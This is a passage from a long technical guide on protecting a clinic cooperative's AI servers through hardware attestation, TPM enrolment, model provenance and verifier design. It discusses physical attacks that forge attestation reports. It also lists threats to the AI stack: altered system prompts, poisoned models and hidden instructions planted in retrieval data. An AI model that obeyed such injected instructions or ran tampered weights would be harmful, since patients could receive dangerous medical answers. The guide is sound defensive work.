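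TEE.fail matters more to the clinics because it works on the servers they would buy. Chuang and colleagues took the signing key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software, on any computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine but didn't forge attestation reports.

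Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. Only the processor's report ties a GPU report to a machine, so by forging a processor report they could pass off another computer's GPU report as their own. They then ran, without TEE protection, a notebook service and a chat interface for a language model, and both passed attestation. In the clinic network, this attack would let clinic 23 read every query it received while its server continued to pass all of the verifier's checks.

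### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel told the WireTap researchers that it had already excluded such attacks in a 2021 paper and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, keeps that position. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

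Chip makers assume that a server sits in a guarded building, but many of their customers buy TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever runs the building. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the appeal of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation holds against a dishonest administrator who attacks through software, but not against one who physically tampers with the hardware.

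According to a November technical paper from Intel (2025), its memory encryption still gives partial confidentiality against physical attacks, but no defence against replaying old data. An optional mode, available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 models, adds partial protection against tampering by storing a short check value with each block of memory. The cooperative should switch this mode on. It helps against Battering RAM, a related 2025 attack that redirects memory accesses, though it doesn't stop somebody from watching the memory traffic.

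Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't repair the encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update. Intel's older desktop version of SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. But it could protect only up to 512 megabytes, far less than a large model needs, while the server version was meant to protect a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

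Some attacks on attestation keys don't require opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The cooperative should therefore avoid that generation, even for servers that clinics guard well.

### Execution, measurement and custody

People often treat a successful attestation as proof that a machine is safe. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates three claims that this runs together:

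- Confidential execution: the hardware isolates the workload and encrypts its memory.
- Measurement: the machine runs particular software with particular settings.
- Custody: a known party controls the machine and protects it from tampering.

Chip makers supply the first two. Before 2025, one could argue that a valid report also implied the third, since reports were supposed to be impossible to forge. Now a verifier needs separate evidence of custody. Reports from protected virtual machines certify what code is running but not where, which *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) calls a "fundamental blind spot."

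A custody endorsement is a signed statement that fills this gap. Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), uses an identifier in the certificate that Intel issues for each server platform. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define the format. The clinics could use it like this:

1. When clinic 23 installs its protected server, the cooperative reads the platform's identifier from Intel's certificate.
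2. The cooperative signs a statement that the platform with this identifier belongs to clinic 23, with a start and end date.
3. When clinic 9 asks for a verdict, the verifier first checks the processor's report in the usual way.
4. The verifier then compares the identifier in Intel's certificate with the one in the cooperative's statement. If they match, it adds the owner's name to its findings.

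This stops an outsider who buys a second-hand server, extracts its key and tries to join as clinic 23. The outsider can forge reports with that key, but Intel's certificate ties it to the second-hand server's identifier, which the cooperative never endorsed.

The endorsement doesn't stop clinic 23's owner from opening the server and forging reports. The forged reports would carry the right identifier, and the statement "this platform belongs to clinic 23" would still be true. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A cloud company can reasonably assume that its guards keep such attackers out. In the cooperative, the named owner is a possible attacker, so the cooperative should sign the endorsement only after somebody else has inspected the server.

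POE is unfinished standards work, although Sakurai reports that Intel now ships it with its attestation software. POE has no built-in way to cancel a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one last five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset of the platform's identity when it changes hands. The reset gives the platform a new identifier and makes the old endorsements useless.

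POE covers only Intel platforms. AMD can tie a report to a particular operator, but it designed that feature for cloud companies. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation certify the chip identifiers of its Intel, AMD or Arm machines and publish a list of cancelled certificates. In tests of a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel platforms. TEE Anchor is therefore a plausible choice for a cooperative with mixed hardware, though Sakurai has yet to deploy it in a working network.

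### Witnesses instead of owners

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a group of independent organisations that check where a machine is and who controls it, then record the chip's identifier and location in a shared registry. According to Sakurai, the alliance can require evidence including visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority of members must approve each addition to the registry.

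The alliance plans three levels of assurance. The first uses human witnesses. It was the only level in operation when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, and the public could not yet search the registry. The second will add a cryptographic link to a TPM in the data centre. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the protocol behind this link as combining a root of trust from the chip maker with one from the data-centre operator. The third will monitor machines continuously.

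The essay argues that human witnesses don't scale, because somebody has to check every processor. That's a serious problem for a network with thousands of anonymous machines, but the clinics have only six protected servers and forty appliances, and their staff probably meet anyway. For them, witnesses seem a better model than an owner's signature. Two people from other clinics could inspect clinic 23's server, and the cooperative could sign the endorsement based on their report.

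One reader of the essay objected that this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the attacks defeat a TEE when an attacker physically holds the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement addresses this because the company keeps the machine in its own building. He agreed that this concentrates trust in a few companies, and presented POE and Proof of Cloud as ways for others to become endorsers.

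The objection is right that endorsement moves trust without removing it. Bronk and colleagues say a POE is "only as trustworthy" as its signer. But moving trust can still be worthwhile. Without endorsements, clinic 9 has to trust whoever holds each server. With them, clinic 23's owner also has to get an attack past two named inspectors, who gain nothing from it and would have to explain themselves if it were discovered. This protection fails if the inspectors collude with the owner or sign without looking. It also doesn't help against a government that can legally compel all forty clinics to hand over data.

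### How the attacked networks responded

Phala (2025) responded to WireTap on the day it was disclosed, announcing that it was shutting down its SGX machines and moving to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. It described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX as well, including deployments that used Phala's software.

Most networks controlled who could join. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* sums up the published responses: "Everyone moved to permissioned. Or was already there." The WireTap paper had recommended this: "We recommend not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". Secret now lets machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Any other machine must be on an approved list or be voted in. BuilderNet,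 a network that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, already admitted only known operators.

This was a hard concession for blockchain projects, many of which wanted anyone to be able to take part. The clinics lose nothing by it, because a cooperative already has a membership list, and each member has an address, a professional licence and a reason to care about its reputation.

### Darkbloom's approach on members' Macs

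Darkbloom tries to protect queries on machines that have no TEE for large workloads. Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* describes it as a research initiative to run AI models on underused Macs owned by the network's members. Like clinic 23, these members hold machines that process other people's queries.

According to Darkbloom, the user's request is encrypted before it goes to a central coordinator, which passes it to a Mac. Only a key generated in that Mac's secure hardware can decrypt it. While the model works on the request, macOS prevents debugging tools from attaching to the program. Darkbloom says this removes the "practical software paths" by which the Mac's owner could watch, a narrower claim than saying the owner can't watch.

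The isolation therefore depends on macOS. The Secure Enclave protects the key, but the query and the answer sit in ordinary memory, where only the operating system keeps the owner from accessing them. The Ritual developer compares this barrier's strength to that of a hardened Linux container under attack from its own host. A flaw in macOS that gave the owner full control could expose the queries. Darkbloom does benefit because Apple mounts the memory in the same package as the processor. Macs with Apple processors have no memory slots, so the devices used in WireTap and TEE.fail wouldn't fit.

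Darkbloom also says that each Mac proves which Darkbloom build and settings it is running. Apple's certificate covers only Apple's system, so this part of the proof presumably depends on Darkbloom's software and on macOS protecting it. Eigen Labs controls the coordinator, which checks each Mac's hardware identity privately, so users have to trust the result. A clinic cooperative could use the design for less sensitive queries, but it would need to run its own coordinator.

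### Why secrets and answers need opposite arrangements

Adding more machines makes it easier to catch a wrong answer but harder to keep a secret.

Suppose that each of the forty appliances has a 1 per cent chance per year that somebody opens it and takes control of it, and that these events are independent. The figure is invented, since nobody has good data on it. If all forty appliances hold the same secret, it stays safe only if nobody opens any of them:

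chance of a leak = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Now suppose that clinic 9 asks three appliances the same question and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. An attacker needs to control two or three of them to decide the result:

chance of a bad majority = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Asking three appliances instead of one reduces privacy, because any of them can leak the question. If clinic 9 uses the same three all year, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. That is about a hundred times the chance that a majority of them are bad.

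| Yearly chance per appliance | Secret on all 40 leaks | Secret on 6 leaks | At least 1 of 3 is bad | Majority of 3 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 33% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 87% | 26% | 14% | 0.7% |

Separate keys limit the damage from a break-in, though they don't make one less likely. If each appliance has a 1 per cent risk of being opened in a year, there's a 33 per cent chance that somebody opens at least one of the forty. If one shared key unlocks every clinic's records, a single break-in exposes all forty clinics, which averages out to about 13 a year. If each appliance has its own key, the average falls to 0.4.

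The weakest assumption is independence. If one contractor maintains all three appliances and has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance of a bad majority is at least 1 per cent, more than thirty times the figure above. Clinic 9 should therefore pick three machines with different owners and maintenance staff.

Multi-party computation can ease the trade-off by letting several machines calculate a result together without any of them seeing the whole input. The Ritual developer warns that it adds time and network traffic. It is probably too slow for everyday queries to a large language model, but it could suit a rare operation such as signing with a shared key.

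### Rules for the forty clinics

No single secret should give access to the whole network. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node of the Secret Network and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. Each clinic's appliance should therefore generate its own keys and use them to encrypt its records. If the cooperative needs a common key, for example to sign updates to the shared index, it should keep that key on one or two well-guarded machines that don't answer queries.

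Patient queries should go to one protected server at a time, with names and other identifying details removed where possible. The server should delete each query after answering it. Each connection should use temporary keys, so that somebody who opens the server in June can't decrypt traffic recorded in March. Questions about public guidelines contain nothing secret, so clinic 9 can send them to three appliances and compare the answers.

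Only machines on the cooperative's list should be able to join the network, and the list should identify individual chips as well as clinics. Otherwise a clinic could pass inspection with one server and connect a different one. The membership agreement should let inspectors visit without notice and make opening a protected server a breach of contract.

Seals and inspections then have to replace a data centre's guards. Before sealing a new server, two witnesses from other clinics should look for anything unusual between the processor and the memory. On an Intel server, they should also supervise a reset of the platform's identity, so that a key extracted before delivery becomes useless. They can then put numbered seals across the case and paint glitter nail varnish over the screws. A close-up photograph of the varnish records a random pattern that is difficult to reproduce.

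A seal doesn't prevent a 15-minute attack, but it leaves evidence for the next visit unless the owner can replace it convincingly, and an owner has plenty of time to practise. If inspectors come every three months, an attack at a random moment goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average, compared with six months if they come once a year. If the case also had two locks and two different clinics each held one key, the host couldn't open it alone without leaving marks.

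If the inspectors find a broken seal, the cooperative has to treat the server's old identity as stolen and stop accepting it, even if the server looks untouched. The owner may have copied the signing key, and the copy would still work after the seal is replaced.

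## Enrolling appliances and recording what they should run

The witnesses who inspect and seal an appliance can enrol it on the same visit. Enrolment puts the machine on the cooperative's list, ties its TPM to a named clinic and records what the machine should run. The verifier relies on these records, so every later check can miss a mistake made during enrolment.

### Enrolling clinic 23's appliance

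The clinics could do much of this with Keylime, an open-source attestation system for Linux. It has an agent on each appliance, a registrar that handles enrolment and a verifier that checks evidence afterwards. The full procedure might go like this:

1. When the appliance arrives, somebody writes down its serial number and components. NVIDIA recommends the same first step to organisations that manage its desktop AI machines.
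2. The registrar follows the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key up to the maker's root certificate.
3. The registrar encrypts a random secret so that only this TPM can recover it, and only if the TPM also holds the key that will sign quotes. If the right secret comes back, both keys are in the same chip.
4. Two witnesses sign a record that lists clinic 23's name, the serial number and a hash of the endorsement key.
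5. The witnesses start the appliance from the cooperative's own software image and save the boot log and a signed quote.
6. Somebody who wasn't at the visit compares the log with the expected values and approves or refuses the machine.
7. The TPM generates a new key, and the cooperative issues an expiring certificate for it. Clinic 23's appliance uses this key to identify itself to other members.

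An owner could cheat at step 3 by forwarding the challenge to a TPM in another machine. The witnesses can prevent this by disconnecting the appliance from the network and carrying the challenge over on a USB stick.

Some manufacturers give each machine an identity at the factory. Keylime's *IDevID and IAK* explains that the certificate for this identity can include the serial number, which lets an organisation enrol machines automatically at distant sites. Keylime's registrar also accepts machines without a factory identity by default, so an administrator who wants to require one has to change a setting. The factory identity is permanent, whereas the certificate in step 7 is what SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity* calls a local identity, which the owner issues and can revoke or replace. The clinics need both, because the manufacturer knows which machine it built but not which clinic has it.

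The link between the clinic's name and its TPM must also resist later changes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-13609* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a Keylime flaw that let an attacker register a different TPM under an existing machine's identifier, overwriting the original registration. A stranger's computer could have become "clinic 23" this way. Red Hat's *RHSA 2025:23852* (2025) delivered a fix for one of the company's Linux releases that December. The cooperative should try this attack when testing whatever software it uses, and confirm that the registrar rejects the new TPM.

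### If malware was there before the first boot

The easiest way to get reference values is to copy them from the machine itself. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* gives a command that turns the current boot log into a policy. If clinic 23's bootloader already contains malware, this command adds the malware's hash to the approved list, so the appliance passes every check and would fail if somebody removed the malware.

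The expected values therefore have to come from somewhere else. Keylime's policy tool can also scan a package repository or a file system, so the cooperative can use a clean computer to calculate hashes from the supplier's original packages.

Comparing appliances can also reveal a single altered machine, because machines of the same model with the same firmware and software should produce the same value in register 4, which covers the bootloaders and kernel. The comparison fails if the factory or a shared installer altered all forty.

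Malicious firmware that runs before the first measurement can record a clean hash in place of its own, and neither independent values nor a comparison will detect it. The cooperative then depends on the main chip to check the first firmware before running it, so it has good reason to ask the maker whether the chip does this.

If the cooperative later discovers that an appliance's first boot was compromised, it should cancel the appliance's certificate, replace every key the appliance received and treat the data it handled as exposed. It can then enrol the machine again from the beginning. Correcting the baseline (the full set of reference values for the machine) isn't enough because, although the malware couldn't copy private keys out of the TPM, it could use the TPM to sign things and could copy any disk key that the TPM released to the operating system.

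### Where reference values come from

The maker supplies an appliance's reference values for the firmware, the operating-system supplier provides those for the kernel and programs, and the cooperative provides those for the model. IETF's *Network Device RIV* (2022), an early draft of the guidance by Fedorkow and colleagues, lets the verifier's owner choose the sources, so the cooperative can accept some values from the maker and supply the rest itself.

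The network's operator will probably have to supply many of the reference values. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements*, the TPM in NVIDIA's network switch reports registers 0 to 7, but NVIDIA publishes references only for register 0, which covers the core firmware, and register 7, which covers the secure boot policy. A verifier with only those references couldn't check the bootloaders and kernel measured in register 4. Some of the gaps are hard to avoid, since register 1 records the machine's configuration and register 5 includes its disk partition table, both of which can differ between healthy machines.

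For GPUs, NVIDIA runs a service that publishes known-good states of its firmware and drivers. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* warns that verification fails when the service has no entry for the installed driver or firmware. If NVIDIA revokes an entry, it tells the owner to switch to another version. The protected servers can therefore run only drivers that have a current entry, even if a newer driver would be faster. Commercial use of NVIDIA's confidential computing also requires a paid licence.

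Operating systems change so often that a list of file hashes soon goes out of date, so Fedora signs individual files. *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI* explains that a verifier can check these signatures with Fedora's public certificate, and that ordinary updates include signatures for the new files. Red Hat has signed each file in its packages since Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, according to *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem*. But an old file with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, so the verifier also has to enforce minimum versions.

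Fixed register values are fragile for the same reason. Keylime's documentation recommends checking the boot log against rules instead, such as "accept either of these two kernels".

Reproducible builds can provide a trustworthy hash for software that the cooperative writes or compiles itself. With such a build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so technicians at clinics 4 and 31 could each build the filter program and compare hashes. If the hashes match, an attacker could have tampered with the program only by compromising both computers or something they share. Matching hashes don't show that the source code is safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* mentions reproducible builds only as extra evidence for high-assurance deployments, and the clinics should probably use them only for their own small programs.

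### Platform values that a member can't override

Clinics will want to add their own items, such as a letter template or a link to their appointment system. But if each clinic could edit its whole baseline, the owner of clinic 23 could approve a modified kernel.

Spina and colleagues address this with a two-tier baseline. The platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software. The customer adds values for its own applications but can't replace the vendor's. To enforce this, the verifier must distinguish the two sets, for instance by checking which key signed each one.

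In the clinic network, the cooperative would take the vendor's role:

| Tier | Who signs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The cooperative | Firmware, kernel, attestation agent, AI server, shared model, filter rules |
| Local | Each clinic | Letter templates, appointment software, the clinic's own documents |

If clinic 23 publishes a local list that includes the hash of a modified kernel, the verifier ignores that entry because only the cooperative's key can approve a kernel.

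The same rule applies to the documents the model searches. In Spina and colleagues' scheme, a customer can add sources within the limits the platform sets. Clinic 23 could add its own price list, but it couldn't restore a website the cooperative had banned.

The two tiers stop a rogue member but make the cooperative's signing key more dangerous, because anyone who controls it can approve malware for all forty clinics. The cooperative should require signatures from several people at different clinics, say three out of five, before a platform baseline takes effect.

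### Measuring the model and the files around it

An AI model's behaviour depends on much more than its weights:

| Part | What a malicious change could do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replace the model or remove its safety training | Hash, or authenticated decryption |
| Tokenizer, which converts text to numbers and back | Print "increase" where the model chose "decrease" | Hash in a signed list |
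| System prompt | Tell the model to ignore drug interactions | Hash whenever the server loads it |
| Filter rules | Let dangerous answers through | Hash whenever the server loads them |
| Retrieval index | Return a false dose or hidden instructions | Signed list of sources, plus a hash of the index |
| Tool definitions | Send a prescription lookup to an attacker's server | Hash, plus limits enforced outside the model |

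Spina and colleagues want the model's publisher to sign a single list that covers the weights, tokenizer and configuration. This prevents anyone from pairing genuine weights with an altered tokenizer. They also advise developers to keep filter rules in separate files. If the rules are part of the program, changing a rule changes the program's hash, but nobody can tell from the hash that a rule was the cause.

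The cooperative should build the retrieval index once, sign the finished file and distribute it. A list of approved documents is not enough to protect the index, which usually stores each passage with numbers that represent its meaning. Someone could change those numbers without altering any document, so that a question about children's doses brings up the page for adults.

Tool definitions tell the model which outside programs it can call and how to call them. Spina and colleagues don't include them in their list of AI controls, but Microsoft counts them among the components that need evidence of origin. Microsoft also recommends a separate program that decides which of the model's requested actions to allow, and the clinics should measure that program too.

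Many AI servers use Python, and Python programs can load or generate code while they run. Spina and colleagues warn that file measurements may miss such code. The cooperative can reduce the risk by putting every approved script in a read-only image and blocking the server from downloading others.

### How long it takes to check a 100-gigabyte file

The delay that led Spina and colleagues to reject hashing the weights at boot depends on the disk and the processor. Suppose that one processor core can hash 2 gigabytes a second and that decryption keeps up with the disk:

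| Method | Fast disk, 5 GB per second | Slow disk, 0.5 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Load the file without checking it | 20 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Hash the whole file, then load it | 50 + 20 = 70 seconds | 200 + 200 = 400 seconds |
| Check the file while decrypting it | About 20 seconds | About 200 seconds |

An extra 50 seconds would matter to a cloud service that starts new machines all day, but hardly matters to a clinic's appliance that restarts once a month. Hashing the file before loading it has another weakness, because somebody with administrator rights could change the file between the two steps.

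Authenticated encryption attaches a short check value, called a tag, to the encrypted data to detect alterations. AES-GCM, a common method, can encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one message, so software has to split a 100-gigabyte file into pieces. It should also number the pieces so that nobody can rearrange them.

The same key encrypts and decrypts, so an owner who extracts it from an ordinary appliance can encrypt a different model with valid tags. Last year's model also still passes if the cooperative never changed the key. Spina and colleagues therefore recommend recording a digest, or hash, as attestation evidence so that the verifier can see which file the machine decrypted.

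Because the clinics use an open-weight model, encryption wouldn't keep anything secret. A signed list of hashes would probably suit them better. If the cooperative splits the file into 64-megabyte pieces, it needs about 1,560 hashes, which take up 50 kilobytes. The appliance checks each piece as it loads and records the hash of the list in its TPM. It uses several cores for the checks so that the disk remains the bottleneck. The verifier still needs a measurement of the loading program, because an altered program could skip the checks.

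### Why a clean runtime can load a poisoned file

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the cooperative approved. Suppose somebody uploads a poisoned copy of a popular model under a similar name, and a technician downloads it by mistake. The cooperative hashes it, approves it and sends it to all forty clinics. Every appliance then loads the poisoned model, even though its hardware is genuine and its software is approved.

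Microsoft wants a verifier to require both attestation and provenance, because an attested machine can load a poisoned file and a genuine file can run on a compromised machine. Provenance is a record of where a file came from and what people did to it.

Compressing a model often breaks the record linking it to its publisher. Clinics will probably run a version that stores each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits in memory. The compressed file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature on the original no longer covers it. The cooperative can restore the link by recording the original file's hash, the compression tool and its settings, and the hash of the compressed file. A second technician should repeat the conversion. With simple compression methods, the two compressed files should be identical.

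Microsoft goes further and treats the computer that builds a file as another machine to attest. It also wants on-site changes to show up as deviations from the baseline rather than become a new baseline unnoticed. Even a perfect record can't rule out that the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, so the clinics still have to test the model before they approve it.

### Linking an answer to the model that produced it

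If clinic 9 receives a harmful answer in March, it may want to know in June which model produced that answer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tests one way to keep that evidence. An AI agent can already keep a signed log of its actions, but the software that produces the log might be the software at fault. Sokolov adds a TPM quote to each record.

The quote covers a register that contains the model's measurement. Sokolov combines the verifier's nonce with a hash of the logged outcome, so the TPM signs the outcome and the model's measurement together. The experiment ran on one workstation with a software TPM, a program that imitates the chip:

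| What Sokolov tried | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model measurement | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome attached to a valid quote | Rejected |

The second case is the most useful for the clinics, because the log could look normal while the quote showed that the appliance had loaded a different model.

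Sokolov acknowledges that the experiment used a software TPM, which provides no hardware protection, and a simple substitute verifier that didn't check certificates from a chip maker. The log was synthetic, and the "model measurement" was a made-up digest, not the hash of a real model file. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol can tell these four cases apart, but not that an actual appliance would measure its model correctly.

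The TPM also signs whatever outcome the software gives it, so the link is only as reliable as that software. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, clinic 9 can't confirm the answer by asking the same question again. Sokolov notes that reproducing the answer would require recording the state of the random number generator and keeping the numerical software unchanged.

### Releasing keys only on good evidence

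Under key release, a server hands over a decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation. NVIDIA's guide for self-hosted models is for companies that want to run their model on a customer's hardware without revealing the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps:

1. The model's owner builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the model and writes a policy for releasing the key. A key server on the customer's premises holds the key and the policy.
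2. The customer starts the image inside a TEE, with the GPU in confidential mode.
3. The verifier sends a nonce and checks the processor's report, the GPU's report and the measurements of the image. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled protections and revoked certificates.
4. The key server confirms the requester's identity and the verdict, then sends the key over an encrypted connection.
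5. The virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory and begins to accept queries.

The clinics could use the same steps to protect patient data. Suppose clinic 9 wants a protected server to summarise 200 discharge letters overnight. The clinic encrypts the letters with a single-use key and sends them to the server. The server gets the key only after it passes attestation, so it can't read the letters if it fails.

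An ordinary appliance can protect its own disk in a similar way. Its TPM can seal the disk key to certain register values, which means it releases the key only when the registers match. A thief who starts a stolen appliance with different software then can't read the records on its disk.

Approved software can still do harm when the evidence is good. NVIDIA excludes several dangers from what its design covers, including a malicious image from the model's owner, flaws in the AI server, a dishonest key administrator, physical attacks, and an application that logs the queries it receives. Query logging seems the most likely accident in a clinic. A developer could leave detailed logging on and the cooperative could approve the image. The server would then pass every check while writing patients' details to a log.

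The cooperative should test refusals as well as approvals. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* suggests confirming that an approved machine gets a harmless test key. A machine should not get the key if its image has been altered, its GPU is in the wrong mode or a certificate has expired.

### Updating forty appliances

Every legitimate update changes some measurements. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires someone to record and approve the new values before the key server releases production keys again. The cooperative has to do this for forty machines without shutting them all down.

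Suppose release 8 contains a kernel fix and new filter rules, and will replace release 7:

1. On Monday, two technicians prepare release 8 separately and compare the hashes.
2. On Tuesday, they install it on a spare appliance of each hardware model and record the new measurements. They confirm that the spare receives a test key and that a deliberately altered copy doesn't.
3. On Wednesday, three authorised people sign the new reference values. The verifier now accepts release 7 or release 8, although no clinic has installed release 8 yet.
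4. On Thursday, two clinics install it and use it over the weekend.
5. The following week, the other 38 clinics install it, about ten a day. Each appliance reseals its disk key to the new register values before it restarts.
6. Two weeks after publication, the verifier stops accepting release 7.

The cooperative should keep the values for release 7 in case release 8 is faulty. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* also calls for preserving the old values in case of a rollback. Restoring release 7 should require new signatures, since otherwise an attacker could return an appliance to a version with known vulnerabilities.

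During the overlap, the verifier should accept either complete release but no mixture of their files. If four files changed, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and the technicians tested only two. An old filter with a new system prompt might let through answers that both releases would have blocked.

A long overlap gives clinics time to install the update, but it also lets a dishonest owner stay on release 7 and exploit the flaw that release 8 fixes. If the flaw is serious, the cooperative should shorten the overlap from two weeks to a day or two and accept that some appliances will drop out of the network until somebody updates them.

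### When every appliance fails at once

Suppose nobody turned off automatic updates, and all forty appliances install a new kernel and restart overnight. Register 4 changes on every machine, but the verifier has only the old values. By the time the clinics open, every appliance has failed attestation and can't exchange queries. If the appliances also sealed their disk keys to register 4, no clinic can open its own patient records. Red Hat warns that kernel and system updates cause attestation to fail if the policy was copied from the machine's earlier state.

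Nobody has attacked the network, but a malicious update from a compromised server would produce the same pattern of failures. Before anyone approves the new values, somebody should download the supplier's packages on a separate computer, check their signatures, calculate the expected values and compare them with what the appliances report. Copying the values from one of the failing appliances and approving them would be quickest, but if the update was malicious, this would approve the malware on all forty machines.

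An upgrade can leave an appliance unable to unlock its own disk. To prevent this, LF Edge, a Linux Foundation group, describes a system for remote devices that saves the disk key with a central controller during the upgrade. However, a central store of forty disk keys would be an attractive target. Each clinic could instead keep a recovery key on paper in its own safe.

Appliances can also fail attestation without any change on site, because a supplier's reference data is missing, revoked or wrong. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which one mismatched measurement may cause GPU attestation to fail, and Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. The cooperative could keep one or two of its six protected servers on the previous approved driver, if that driver has no serious known flaw. The clinics would then have less capacity, but still have a protected server,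 if there were a problem with the newest driver's reference data.

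## Deciding who checks the evidence

Whoever runs the verifier decides, in practice, which appliances belong to the network. An operator who forgets to load new reference values can shut out many appliances that should pass, and a dishonest operator can deliberately exclude one clinic or approve an appliance that should have failed.

### Four places to put the verifier

The simplest arrangement is one central verifier on a server at the cooperative's office. It's cheap, and every clinic gets the same verdict. But the server's administrator, or anyone who breaks into it, controls admission for the whole network.

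A hardware maker or cloud company could run the verifier instead. It has staff who follow new security flaws and little reason to favour one clinic over another. But the cooperative would still have to supply the reference values for its model or check the model itself. The company could also end the service and lock out all forty clinics at once.

Several members could each run a verifier, with a rule about how many must agree, or every appliance could check the others itself. Birkholz and colleagues allow the relying party and the verifier to be the same machine, so clinic 9 could collect clinic 23's evidence and judge it without asking anyone. Forty appliances would make 40 × 39 = 1,560 checks in each round, which is manageable, but keeping forty verifiers up to date is harder. A clinic with an old list would refuse good machines or accept machines with known vulnerabilities.

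| Arrangement | Who could admit a bad appliance | Who could lock out a good one | When a verifier is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central verifier | Its administrator or an intruder | The same people | Nobody gets new verdicts |
| Vendor or cloud | The company or an intruder there | The same people | Nobody gets new verdicts, and the clinics can't repair it |
| Five member verifiers, three must agree | Three operators together | Three operators together | Nothing changes until a third one fails |
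| Appliances check one another | Each clinic, for its own queries only | Each clinic, for its own queries only | Only that clinic stops sending queries |

A relying party doesn't trust any machine without a valid verdict, so a verifier outage eventually stops queries between clinics. Each appliance can still serve its own clinic's patients.

### What a three-of-five rule can and can't prevent

Suppose clinics 4, 12, 19, 27 and 31 each run a verifier, and an appliance needs approval from three of them. Three colluding operators can admit a bad appliance, because they supply all three approvals. They can also block a good one, because only two other verifiers are left to approve it. Two colluding operators can do neither while the other three verifiers are working.

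In general, if *k* of *n* verifiers must approve, *k* colluders can admit a bad appliance and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a good one:

| Approvals needed | Colluders who can admit a bad appliance | Colluders who can block a good one | Verifiers that can be down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Outages make blocking easier. If two of the five verifiers are down, the other three must all approve, so one hostile operator can lock out a clinic. Admitting a bad appliance still takes three hostile operators.

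If each operator independently has a 5 per cent chance of turning dishonest in a year (an illustrative figure), a central verifier's operator has that same chance, while the chance that at least three of five operators turn dishonest is about 0.12 per cent. Similarly, a verifier that is down 2 per cent of the time is unavailable for about 175 hours a year. If five such verifiers fail independently, at least three would be down together for about 40 minutes a year.

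These figures assume that failures are independent, which often won't be true. If all five verifiers run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can deceive all five. The cooperative should also have different people sign the platform baseline and run the verifiers. If the three baseline signers also run three of the verifiers, they can approve malware and then admit the machines that run it.

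Clinic 9's appliance should count the approvals itself, so that nobody has to trust a central server to do it. It stores the five verifiers' public keys and checks for three valid signatures on the same statement. The verifiers can also share one quote. Each contributes a random number, and the TPM signs a hash of all five. Each verifier can then confirm that the quote was made after it generated its number.

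Honest verifiers with the same evidence and the same reference values should reach the same verdict. If the vote splits, somebody should find out whether one verifier has outdated reference values or one operator is cheating.

The verifiers need checking too. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can first ask a verifier for evidence about the verifier itself, and accept its results only if that evidence passes. One side has to reveal its evidence first. Here it should probably be the verifier, because its software is the same at all five clinics and so its evidence reveals little.

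### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes by which evidence and verdicts can travel. In the passport model, the appliance fetches its verdict in advance:

1. Clinic 23's appliance sends its evidence to the verifiers.
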